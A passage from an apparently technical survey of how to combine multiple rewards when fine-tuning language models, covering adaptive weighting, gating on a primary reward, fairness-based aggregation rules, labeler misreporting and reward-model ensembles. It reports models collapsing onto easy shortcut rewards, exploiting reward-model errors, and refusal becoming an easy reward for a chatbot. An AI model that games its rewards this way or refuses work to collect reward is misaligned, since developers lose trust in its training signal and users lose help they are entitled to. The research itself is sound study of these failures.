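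A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. At a strength of 0.01 the models still collapsed, and at 1 they barely improved on their starting accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues instead change the weights during training. Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), gives a reward more weight if it is lower than the others, varies a lot relative to its average, or has stopped improving. It turns each signal into a number, multiplies the three, and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

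Suppose all three rewards are 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, and these averages are not changing. With the default settings, AMRP gives accuracy a weight of 2.60 and the other two 0.20 each. A correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.60, while a wrong answer that passes on both earns 0.40. Accuracy counts 13 times as much as format. A power mean of the average rewards with p = −1.3 implicitly weights them in about the same ratio. AMRP therefore resembles a non-linear rule that averages each reward before combining them, except that its weights also depend on variability and progress.

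With GRPO, AMRP raised average accuracy to 60.7%, against 37.5% for equal fixed weights. Format scores fell from 94.4 to 70.2 and length scores from 94.2 to 69.3, so the equal average of all three scores fell from 75.4 to 66.8. AMRP's result is better only if accuracy matters more than format and length. It surely does to a mathematics student, but equal weights don't reflect that priority.

The gain also varied by algorithm, from 23 points with GRPO to only 4.7 with GDPO and 3.5 with PPO, where fixed weights had done less damage. On a task that required answers with citations, AMRP raised a Llama model's correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. Because both rewards rose, the resulting policy would also score higher under a weighted sum. For helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, the Qwen model's average score rose only from 78.9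 to 79.5.

Raising the weight of whichever reward is low may not be enough by itself. Yuan and colleagues also tested a simpler method that does this. It reached 43.5% accuracy with GRPO and 43.0% with GDPO, and the GDPO result was well below the 52.5% for fixed weights. With PPO it reached 55.7%, slightly above fixed weights, but its format score was only 2.4. Fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards gave 45.9% accuracy with GRPO. Under those weights, a short wrong guess that satisfies format and length gets the same total reward as a correct answer that satisfies neither. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a stronger fixed preference for accuracy.

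Lu and colleagues give an objective more weight when its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the other objectives' gradients, so that learning it also helps the others. Conciseness, which the model learned quickly, fell from a third of the weight to about a fifth, and accuracy gained most of the difference. With GRPO, accuracy was 83.6%, the same as for a fixed sum that favoured accuracy and hadn't collapsed, but responses averaged 650 tokens instead of 831. On two other models, shorter responses meant lower accuracy, and changing the weights helped little.

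Lu and colleagues' other method multiplies the total reward by a larger factor when the latest model extends the Pareto front. This doesn't change the balance between objectives, and in standard GRPO a factor common to all responses should cancel out. The small accuracy gain with GRPO in one setting, from 83.2% to 85.0%, is therefore hard to attribute to the method.

Changing the reward weights may not help once a model has collapsed. Li and colleagues tried a constraint that stopped rewarding brevity soon after more than half of the responses were brief. From then on the model trained on correctness alone, but it never recovered, ending at pass@4 scores of 0.140 and 0.222.

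### Gating on a primary reward

The remedy proposed by Li and colleagues, trust-anchored gating (TAG), gives up symmetry. With one primary reward P and one auxiliary reward A, the combined reward is

P · (1 + λA) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, TAG gives 0 to a wrong answer whether or not it is brief, 0.5 to a long correct answer, and 1 to a brief correct answer. Unlike the minimum, it rewards the intermediate step of solving the problem at length. In the mathematical model, GRPO's average update under TAG leads to serious attempts for any positive λ, as long as those attempts sometimes succeed.

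On the 4B model with the brevity reward, TAG scored 0.581 on pass@4, against 0.220 for the equal sum and 0.634 for correctness alone. Compared with correctness alone, TAG made responses 44% shorter but lowered pass@4 by about five points. The smaller model's accuracy varied only between 25% and 28% as λ ranged from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31% for correctness alone and 12% for the equal sum.

TAG can choose the primary reward automatically. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and picks the reward that moves the model least from its starting behaviour, measured by KL divergence per token. The idea is that shortcuts are usually rare in the original model, so learning one causes a large change. This method picked correctness in every test on the Qwen models. But the reward that moves the model least isn't necessarily the most important one, and a developer who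 knows which objective matters most can choose it as the primary reward directly.

Verma arrived at a similar gate for the search agent. The reward is F + F · σ(F) · (auxiliary terms), where F measures how closely the answer matches the reference answer and σ is the sigmoid function. The factor F · σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 at F = 1. The gate also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so an agent can waste searches on them without losing reward. Verma warns that if almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the agent learns nothing from the auxiliary rewards.

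Verma's later comparisons complicate the case for dropping auxiliary rewards altogether. Training on correctness alone collapsed and led to needless searches, while training on the ungated sum continued but did worse than training on the gated reward. Verma's explanation is that several different rewards can keep training going when one stops providing a signal. However, correctness alone worked well in Li and colleagues' experiments. Some of Verma's results for this agent also conflict with one another, so they are better evidence that the failure occurs than of how much gating helps.

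### When equal concern is the mistake

Format and brevity have little value without a correct answer, so treating them as equal to correctness misrepresents what the developer wants. Lowering p doesn't fix this. In the mathematical model with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, suppose the trainer averages each reward first and maximises the lower average. The theorem no longer applies, and the best policy makes a serious attempt 53% of the time and gives an easy response the other 47%. Both rewards then average 0.53. This avoids a complete collapse, but accuracy is 53% when it could have been 91%, because the rule treats a lack of brevity as being as serious as a lack of correctness.

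A gate fits when one objective has no value unless another succeeds. If each objective has value on its own, a gate leaves some of that value unrewarded. If every objective is essential, as when code must both work and be secure, a product or a minimum describes the goal correctly. However, the model can learn from such a reward only if the objectives are graded or it succeeds often enough early in training.

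It is less clear how a gate should work for a chatbot that must be both helpful and harmless. If helpfulness is the primary reward and λ = 1, a harmful but helpful answer earns 0.5 and a refusal earns 0. If harmlessness is primary, a refusal earns 0.5, so refusing may become the new easy reward. If every attempt to answer is either helpful and harmless or else harmful, more than half of attempts must succeed for answering to earn more than refusing on average. Raising λ to 4 lowers this threshold to 20%, but then answering can earn more than refusing even when nearly 80% of answers are harmful. Li and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, where correctness is the obvious choice for the primary reward.

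When the rewards belong to groups of people, fairness requires treating them symmetrically. Suppose the primary reward is the satisfaction of a hard-to-please group and the auxiliary reward is that of an easy-to-please one. Maximising the equal sum satisfies the first group 10% of the time and the second all the time. A gate on the first group's reward would count the second group's satisfaction only when the first was satisfied too. Maximising the lower of the two groups' average satisfaction satisfies each group 53% of the time. This reduces total satisfaction only slightly, from 1.10 to 1.05, and is much easier to defend than either alternative.

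## What fairness the non-linear rules buy and what it costs

Suppose 90% of a model's users care only about the first reward and 10% only about the second, and everyone must get the same response. The developer can choose A, which scores (9, 1), or D, which scores (6, 6). If each group's weight equals its share of users, A and D compare as follows under each rule.

| Rule | A | D | Minority share above which D wins |
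|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8.2 | 6 | 37.5% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 7.2 | 6 | 18.5% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 5 | 6 | 6.25% |
| Worst objective | 1 | 6 | 0% |

The weighted sum here is the average user's reward, and it favours A. The geometric mean is non-linear but still selects A, because the minority has only a tenth of the weight. At p = −1 the choice switches to D, and the worst-objective rule selects D however small the minority is.

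Choosing D raises the minority's reward from 1 to 6. Out of every 100 users, 10 gain five points each and 90 lose three each, so the minority gains 50 points in total and the majority loses 270. The average reward falls by 2.2 points, or 27%. If the minority were 1% of users, it would gain five points in total and the majority would lose 297, and the worst-objective rule would still select D.

The average user's loss grows more gradually if the model can mix A and D and only average rewards matter. The geometric mean then selects a mix with average rewards of (8.64, 1.6), and the average user loses 0.26 points. At p = −1, the best mix has average rewards of (7.63, 3.28), and the loss is 1.0. The worst-objective rule still selects D every time, and the loss is the full 2.2.

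### What the weights do and what p does

A developer could also protect the minority by giving it more weight. With a weight of 0.4 on the minority, the weighted sum selects D, by 6 to 5.8. But the minority keeps this extra weight even when it is already well off. The sum therefore ranks a response scoring (5, 8) above D, by 6.2 to 6, and the majority loses a point to benefit a group that already scored as high as it did under D. With population weights and p = −1, D beats (5, 8) by 6 to 5.2.

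Weights determine how much a group counts whatever its situation, for example because of its size. The exponent p determines how much more any group counts when it is doing badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use both when deciding whose preferences to ask about. In their setting, an AI simulator guesses people's preferences from their profiles, and a limited budget pays for human labels on some comparisons. The value of a new label is roughly

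expected improvement · w · (u + 0.5)^(ρ−1),

where w is the person's weight, u measures how accurate that person's labels already are, and ρ does the job of p. At ρ = −5, an improvement for someone with u = 0.6 counts about 4.25 times as much as the same improvement for someone with u = 0.9. Belonging to a priority group doubles a person's weight at any level of accuracy.

Ding and colleagues prove that if some allocation of the budget gives every group a required average accuracy, then some choice of group weights makes such an allocation maximise the weighted sum. They also prove that the weights stop mattering when ρ is low enough. If only one allocation maximises the lowest accuracy, lowering ρ eventually leads to it under any positive weights.

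In the experiments with synthetic preferences, ρ was −5 and a tenth of the people had double weight. Using human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels. This gap measures how well the trained model predicts people's preferences, not how satisfied they are with its responses.

### Harsanyi's case for the weighted sum

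The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities is the aggregation theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite it to justify using weighted sums in alignment. It has three premises:

1. Each person values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
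2. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a social utility for each outcome.
3. If every person is indifferent between two options, society is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. By the third premise, the social value of an option depends only on the list of people's expected utilities, so it can be written F(u₁, u₂) for two people. A coin toss between A and C, which scores (1, 9), gives each person an expected utility of 5. Both people are therefore indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome worth (5, 5), so society must value the toss at F(5, 5). By the second premise, society also values it at the average of F(9, 1) and F(1, 9). So

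F(5, 5) = ½F(9, 1) + ½F(1, 9).

The same reasoning applies to every other lottery, so F is linear. The geometric mean fails this test because the left side is 5 and the right side is 3.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights per person, using an impartial observer who has the same chance of being anyone. In the example with a 10% minority, A gives this observer a 90% chance of 9 and a 10% chance of 1, while the alternative gives a certain 6. The observer would choose A because its expected utility is 8.2, compared with 6 for the alternative.

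### Which premise the critics reject

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejected expected-utility reasoning for this kind of choice. He imagined people choosing their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, because they have no sound basis for assigning probabilities and some outcomes would be intolerable. This amounts to giving up the second premise.

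Calling the worst-objective rule "Rawlsian" overstates how much Rawls's work supports using it in alignment. His difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions, comes after equal liberties in priority, and measures people's positions by goods such as income and opportunity, not by their satisfaction with individual decisions.

Any rule that favours balance must violate at least one of Harsanyi's premises, and the order of averaging determines which. If a trainer averages each person's reward before taking the minimum, the coin toss ranks above both A and C, which violates the second premise but preserves the third, Pareto indifference. Taking the minimum for each response before averaging preserves the second premise but violates the third. This order can rank response B, which scores (4, 4), above the coin toss, even though the toss gives everyone a higher expected reward.

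Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but questioned what it shows. Its utilities represent people's choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off people are. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Harsanyi's sum then adds those square roots, so with equal weights it ranks outcomes exactly as a power mean of well-being with p = 0.5 does. On this view, someone can accept all three premises and still give priority to the badly off.

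The best-known statement of prioritarianism, the view that the worse off deserve extra weight, is Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If utility does measure well-being, a prioritarian must also reject the second or third premise. Under prioritarianism, large gains for the better off can still outweigh small losses for the worst off. At p = −1, for example, the 90% majority's preferred option, A, wins again by 6.7 to 6 if it scores (9, 2) instead of (9, 1).

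Prioritarianism also leaves open how fast the extra concern should grow. The power mean follows from the condition that multiplying all rewards by the same number shouldn't change the ranking. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, replace this with the condition that adding the same number to all rewards shouldn't change it. Together with five other axioms, including the transfer principle, this leads to

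(1/α) · log[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N],

with one reward for each of N people. The transfer principle requires α to be zero or negative, and α = 0 stands for the plain average. Apart from a constant, this is the soft minimum with μ = −1/α, so the soft minimum has an axiomatic basis of its own. With 90 people in the majority and 10 in the minority, A scores 7.8 at α = −0.1 and 3.3 at α = −1, so the choice switches from A to D between those values.

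### Small groups with extreme demands

Suppose 1% of users give a reward of 1 to every useful model and a reward of 2 to a model that is nearly useless to everyone else. With the majority's reward listed first, the choice is between (9, 1) and (2, 2). The worst-objective rule selects (2, 2), so out of 100 people, 99 lose seven points each and one gains one point. A power mean with population weights selects (2, 2) only if p is below about −6.6. This is a strong reason to prefer a moderate p to the minimum, because a moderate p still takes the group's size into account.

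Whether the 1% have a claim on everyone else depends on why they are hard to satisfy. Sen objected to utilitarianism with the case of a disabled person who gets less utility than others from any given income. Maximising the sum gives that person less income, because others get more utility from the money. A weighted sum of rewards would similarly neglect users whose dialect or disability makes them harder for the model to serve. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the opposite problem of expensive tastes, such as those of someone who is miserable without champagne. Most people would help the disabled person and not the champagne drinker, but a reward of 1 looks the same in both cases. A developer has to judge which kinds of low-reward users deserve protection before choosing a formula.

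A group whose reward is 1 whatever the model does causes a different problem, because the worst-objective rule ranks all policies equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising the weighted sum while keeping each person's welfare above a floor. If the floor is the highest level that everyone can reach at once, the result is a worst-objective solution, but ties go to the policy with the higher weighted sum, so the group stuck at 1 no longer prevents the model from serving the others.

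This version still fails if the group's reward can rise from 1 to 1.01 only when everyone else's falls enormously, because the floor then rises to 1.01. The developer can set a lower floor instead. In the example with a 10% minority, a floor of 3 leads to a mix with average rewards of 7.8 for the majority and 3 for the minority. The average user gets 7.32, compared with 8.2 with no floor and 6 under the worst-objective rule.

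Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best policy under a set of floors also maximises a weighted sum that gives extra weight only to people held exactly at their floors. In this example, the minority's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.54 while the majority's stays at 0.9. A and D tie under those weights, so the floor selects the right mix of the two.

They tested floors on choices between chatbot responses by 2,387 annotators, estimating a separate set of preferences for each person. When the model maximised total welfare, some people did worse than if it had picked responses at random. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet. The results depend on the assumption that 15 features of a response capture what annotators care about, so some of these people may only seem extreme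 because the features describe their preferences badly.

### Groups that misreport their preferences

A rule that protects whoever is worst off also gives people a reason to look worse off than they are. Suppose one response scores 9 for the majority and 7 for the minority, and another scores 6 and 8. The worst-objective rule selects the first response, but if the minority falsely reports a score of 1 for it, the rule switches to the second, which gives the minority one more point and the majority three fewer. If the rule maximized the population average instead, and rewards had to lie between 0 and 10, a 10% minority could not change the selection in this example by lying.

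Park and colleagues give an example in which one labeler can get the result they want by lying, however many others answer honestly. Each labeler assigns probabilities to two answers according to how strongly they favour each. One labeler gives the first answer 0.6, and all the others give it 0.2. The rule takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 1. If everyone reports honestly, the minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, so the first answer gets 1/3. If the lone labeler reports 13/15 instead of 0.6, the minimums become 0.2 and 2/15, and the first answer gets 0.6, which is that labeler's true preference. With ten labelers, the same lie would move a plain average only from 0.24 to 0.27.

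Weighted sums are open to manipulation too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers who care about different features of a response. One response scores 0.5 on both features, and the other scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both labelers are honest, the totals are 1 and 0.75, so the balanced response wins. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other labeler likes it, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and the other response wins. The first labeler's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0. On larger problems, a single dishonest labeler can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare in the worst case. The paper also proves that labelers can gain by misreporting under *MaxMin-RLHF*.

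Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/k of the best total welfare in the worst case. Their proof uses the classical voting result that such a method must either always follow one particular labeler or always choose between the same two options, either of which can be terrible for everyone else.

Their partial solution takes the median of the labelers' preferences on each feature, since exaggerating doesn't move a median far. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeler provides more data, as long as the model can adjust every feature independently. But a median doesn't protect minorities. If 90% of labelers agree on a feature, the other 10% have no effect on it. The method's guarantee of high average welfare also relies on the median being close to the mean, which isn't true of a population split this way.

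Another honest method is to pick a person at random and answer as that person would want. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons has much the same average effect if labelers choose consistently and the training prompts resemble those the model later receives. With A and D as the options, the model would give A 90% of the time, for average rewards of (8.7, 1.5). The total reward can fall far below the best possible when a small group has a strong preference and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in all four datasets they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and self-driving-car dilemmas.

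Park and colleagues would instead charge each labeler for the harm their report does to the others, as some auctions do. Each labeler's best strategy is then to report honestly, whatever the others report. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge through taxes, or an AI company through what it pays its labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

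It may be enough to limit what a group can gain by lying. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes two conditions that tie a group's influence to its size. The probability of the answer a group wants must be at least some fraction of the group's share of the population, and the group's gain from manipulation must stay below a limit that depends on that share. The worst-objective rule has no such limit, since a group of any size can determine the outcome by appearing to be the worst off.

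### How much data the rules need

Even if everyone is honest, the developer has to learn what each group wants. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyse this problem for the average, the geometric mean and the worst-objective rule. They assume that the developer knows which of M parties made each comparison, and that every party provides n of them. Responses have d features, but the parties' preferences differ along only r directions, which the method learns from all parties together. It then selects the policy that does best under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

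C · √[(r² + d · r² · log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

The factor C is large if any one party's comparisons reveal little about the best policy. To halve the error, the developer needs four times as many comparisons. Having more parties helps because the developer can use all their comparisons to learn the r directions. With 1,000 features, three directions and 1,000 parties, the first two terms add up to about 71, compared with 1,000 if the developer estimated each party's preferences separately.

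The bound is the same for all three rules, so it gives no reason to avoid the worst-objective rule on the grounds that it needs more data. However, the bound is only an upper limit, and the actual errors may differ between rules. Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments with very small minorities suggest that they do, since the worst-objective rule did badly there when its estimate of the minority's preferences was poor.

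Zhong, Gao and colleagues also explain why the developer should keep track of who made each comparison. Suppose half the population gives three responses rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled comparisons, each response wins half the time against each of the others, so a single reward model can't identify the second response as a compromise. With separate rewards, the geometric mean and the worst-objective rule both select it. A plain average still rates all three equally, so in this case the developer needs both the separate rewards and a non-linear rule. The paper considers only policies that always give the same response to a prompt, which excludes choosing randomly between the two extremes.

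### Several models instead of one compromise

The conflict between A and D arises because everyone must get the same response. If the majority could have A and the minority C, every user would get a reward of 9, and there would be no need to choose between the groups. Training a model for every possible set of priorities would be too expensive, but a few models may be enough. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents PALM, a method for finding a small portfolio of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every choice of weights.

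PALM starts with a grid of candidate weights and trains a new model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. This can often be checked without training, because the best achievable weighted sum is a convex function of the weights. Suppose the portfolio contains A and C. With equal weights, each scores 5, but convexity only guarantees that the best score is at most 9. PALM therefore trains a model for equal weights and finds D, which scores 6. For weights of 0.75 and 0.25, convexity now limits the best score to 7.5, halfway between A's 9 at weights of 1 and 0 and D's 6 at equal weights. A scores 7 with those weights, at least 93% of the best, so a developer who accepts a 10% loss needs no new model there. At the end, PALM removes any models that the others make redundant.

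The theoretical limit on portfolio size is loose. With two rewards and typical settings (a multiplicative parameter of 0.1 and an additive parameter of 0.01), it allows more than 500 models, but the portfolios in the experiments were far smaller.

| Task | Rewards used | Candidate weightings | Weightings optimised | Final portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
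| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 of 19 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

These portfolios generally covered the range of weights better than same-sized ones with evenly spaced or random weights, although PALM optimised more models in the process. On the safety task, one of the three models in the evenly spaced portfolio added little, because for one test question equal weights gave almost the same response as putting all the weight on safety. The HelpSteer portfolio, built for four qualities, did only moderately worse when the evaluation included all 19.

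PALM's guarantee concerns weighted sums, which limits its use for fairness. With weights of 0.625 and 0.375, A and D both score 6, so a portfolio that contains A fully covers those weights even if it lacks D. Someone who chose those weights hoping for a compromise could end up with A, whose rewards are (9, 1). The earlier portfolios by Kim and colleagues cover values of p. The limit on their size depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards and on the required accuracy, but not on the number of groups. However, finding them can take many optimisations. In the disaster-relief problem, a portfolio of five policies took 62 optimisations, while a faster approximate method took five and achieved at least 92% of the best score at every p tested.

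A portfolio works well for matters of taste, such as tone or length, where each user's choice affects only that user. Users must know which model suits them, or the developer must find out. A portfolio can't settle disputes over decisions that bind everyone, such as who should get a donated kidney. It also doesn't protect people who aren't users. For example, someone planning a bank robbery would choose the most helpful model in the portfolio, and the people in the bank would have no say in that choice.

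## Reward scales, noise and uncertain weights

Learned rewards have arbitrary zero points, their units may differ, and every score contains some error. In the examples so far, rewards were exact, and a 4 from one reward model meant as much as a 4 from another. How much these differences matter depends on the rule used to combine the rewards.

### Shifts and units

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the arbitrary constant in a learned reward can differ from prompt to prompt, because the Bradley–Terry model only compares responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score on another leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

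Such shifts don't change how a weighted sum ranks responses, but they may change how a non-linear rule ranks them. The table shows which response each rule chooses, with equal weights, from A, which scores (9, 1), B, which scores (4, 4), and C, which scores (1, 9).

| Change to the rewards | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Minimum | Shortfall rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A or C | B | B | B |
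| Add 10 to the second | A or C | A | A | B |
| Add 10 to both | A or C | A or C | B | B |
| Multiply the second by 10 | C | B | A | C |

Adding 10 to both rewards turns A into (19, 11) and B into (14, 14). The minimum still favours B, but the geometric mean now favours A. The geometric mean depends on ratios, and A's larger reward is now less than twice its smaller one, down from nine times.

Multiplying the second reward by 10 turns the options into (9, 10), (4, 40) and (1, 90). The geometric mean still selects B because every option's product grows tenfold. The minimum switches to A because the first reward is now the lowest in every option. In a power mean, multiplying a reward by k has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its weight by k^p, so a trainer who notices the change can correct the weight. The minimum has no weights, so the trainer has to rescale the reward itself.

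These problems don't arise with a single reward. Grand-Clément notes that shifting an expected reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But a KL penalty makes scale matter even for a single reward, because multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by 10.

The Bradley–Terry model gives rewards a unit, but that unit measures how consistently people agree on a comparison rather than how important the objective is. If people agree on which of two answers is shorter 95% of the time and on which is safer 70% of the time, the reward gap is 2.9 points for brevity and 0.85 for safety, even if safety matters more.

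The arbitrary constants cause fewer problems if the trainer averages each reward over prompts before combining the rewards, because only the average constant for each reward then matters. If the trainer combines the rewards of each response first, each prompt's constant can change which objective counts as the worst on that prompt.

### Anchoring the rewards

Xiong and Singh fix each reward's offset by requiring all rewards to have the same average under a known baseline policy. Suppose the baseline gives A, B and C equally often, and both rewards should average 4.67, but the second reward model scores everything 10 points too high. Setting both averages to 4.67 removes the extra 10 points, so B again has the highest minimum reward.

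The value of C must still be chosen. Anchoring both averages at 14.67 would leave B with the highest minimum, but the highest geometric mean would shift to A or C, as in the third row of the table.

The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline always gives response A and the trainer sets the constant C to 5, the anchored rewards are (5, 5) for A, (0, 8) for B and (−3, 13) for response C. The minimum then selects A, which is tied with response C as the most lopsided. Anchoring defines balance as whatever the baseline does, and the worst-objective rule then maximises the smallest improvement over it. This is reasonable if the baseline is an acceptable starting point for every objective, but not if training is meant to correct the baseline's neglect of one of them.

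Some tasks provide better anchors for reward scales. In the molecule-design experiments, each property had a required improvement, which Gao and colleagues used to set both the midpoint and the steepness of the curve that converts the property into a score. Just meeting the requirement therefore scores 0.5 for any property. This conversion raised the success rate with the soft minimum from 37.3% to 47.0%, and the gain with the geometric mean was similar. Helpfulness has no such threshold, so a developer has to set one.

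### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues make one by choosing a reference response for each prompt and calling a response "good" if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's reward. The transformed reward is its logarithm:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Any constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels, because it appears in both r and r_ref.

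The logarithm follows from Wang and colleagues' goal of making the model respond as the reference model would if it gave only good responses. The probability of each response y should be proportional to its probability under the reference model, π₀(y), times the probability that y is good. Training with a KL penalty makes it proportional to π₀(y) · exp(u/β), so with β = 1, u has to be the logarithm of the probability that y is good. Other values of β strengthen or weaken the preference for good responses.

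With several objectives, the trainer adds the transformed rewards. Each is the logarithm of a probability, so their sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the judgments are independent for a given response, this product is the probability that the response is good on every objective, so the sum acts as a logical "and".

Suppose one response beats the references with probability 0.9 on both objectives, and another with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The two responses have the same total raw reward, so training on the plain sum with β = 1 favours neither. Their probabilities of being good on both objectives are 0.81 and 0.45, so training on the transformed sum increases the first response's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 1.8.

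This is the geometric mean again, applied to probabilities instead of rewards. If the judgments overlapped as much as possible instead of being independent, the probability of being good on both would be the lower of the two individual probabilities, and the same argument would lead to aggregating by the minimum.

The implicit weight of each reward is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the probability that people would prefer the reference. For the second response, the weights are 0.55 and 0.01, so a small gain on the weaker objective counts 55 times as much as the same gain on the stronger one. But if both rewards are far below their references, both weights are close to 1 and the rule behaves like a plain sum. Setting the references too high therefore removes the preference for balance, while setting them too low makes the rewards level off too early.

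Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For the combined objective, they set the references at the median or the 75th percentile of the starting model's rewards, depending on the optimisation method. A response won if a larger reward model, which they hadn't used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, both in RLHF and when the system picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses.

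This measure of success is itself a logical "and", which favours the method, but the transformation also helped with a single objective. Raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response 10 times as likely under the raw reward but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one, so the transformed reward gives little incentive to raise scores that are already high. Models trained on it were less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, both of which reward models score too highly. Both parts of the transformation were necessary. For helpfulness, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw reward.

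This rule failed to stop easy rewards from crowding out hard ones when each reward was either 0 or 1. Two objectives measured in comparable units may still differ in importance.

### How errors affect a minimum

Suppose two objectives are equally good for some response, and each reward model's score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The minimum of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

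min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2.

The average of the two scores is unbiased, and the minimum is below it by half the difference between the scores. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2 · s, so its average size is √2 · s · √(2/π), or about 1.13s. The expected minimum is therefore about 0.56s too low. With five equally good objectives it is 1.16s too low, and with ten, 1.54s.

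The error lowers balanced responses the most. When one reward is far below the other, it almost always stays the lower one despite the noise, so the bias nearly disappears. With s = 1, B's expected minimum is 3.44, while that of a response scoring (9, 3.5) is still 3.50. B's true minimum is higher (4 versus 3.5), but training on noisy minimums would on average favour the other response.

Averaging the two scores introduces no bias and reduces the random error to 0.71s. The minimum is biased, and its random error is larger, at 0.83s.

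But the minimum protects against overestimates, because it is too high only if both scores are. It has a 0.05% chance of being more than 2s too high and a 4.5% chance of being more than 2s too low, while the average has a 0.23% chance of each. This asymmetry is useful when a system searches many responses for the highest score, since the search tends to find overestimates.

A broken reward model is a more serious danger. Suppose four reward models give scores from 1 to 9, and a fifth, because of a bug, gives random scores between 0 and 1. The minimum is always the broken model's score, so training gets no useful signal from the other four. In an equally weighted average, the broken model only adds a little noise. If the bug had produced a constant score of 10, that score would never be the minimum, and nothing would protect the broken model's objective.

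A weighted sum can also give unreliable rewards less weight. Li, Chen and colleagues do this in ENCORE, their method for combining ratings under many safety rules. They found that rules whose ratings were spread more evenly over the scale tended to be less accurate at identifying the responses people preferred, so ENCORE gives those rules less weight. An unweighted minimum can't do this, and an unreliable rule whose ratings are often low would determine the result more often than a reliable one.

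### The minimum over several reward models

Because the minimum protects against overestimates, a developer can also train several reward models for the *same* objective and take the lowest of their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment, and trained some of the reward models on data with a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement.

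In the first experiment, a system sampled up to 12,500 responses and returned the one with the highest score. With the wrong labels, true quality eventually fell as the number of samples grew when the system picked by the average score, but not when it picked by the minimum. In PPO training, using the minimum reduced the problem, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which also lowered performance.

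Later work has been less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward model errors but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Models that differed from pretraining onwards worked better together than models that differed only in fine-tuning.

Averaging has the same limitation. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

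σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

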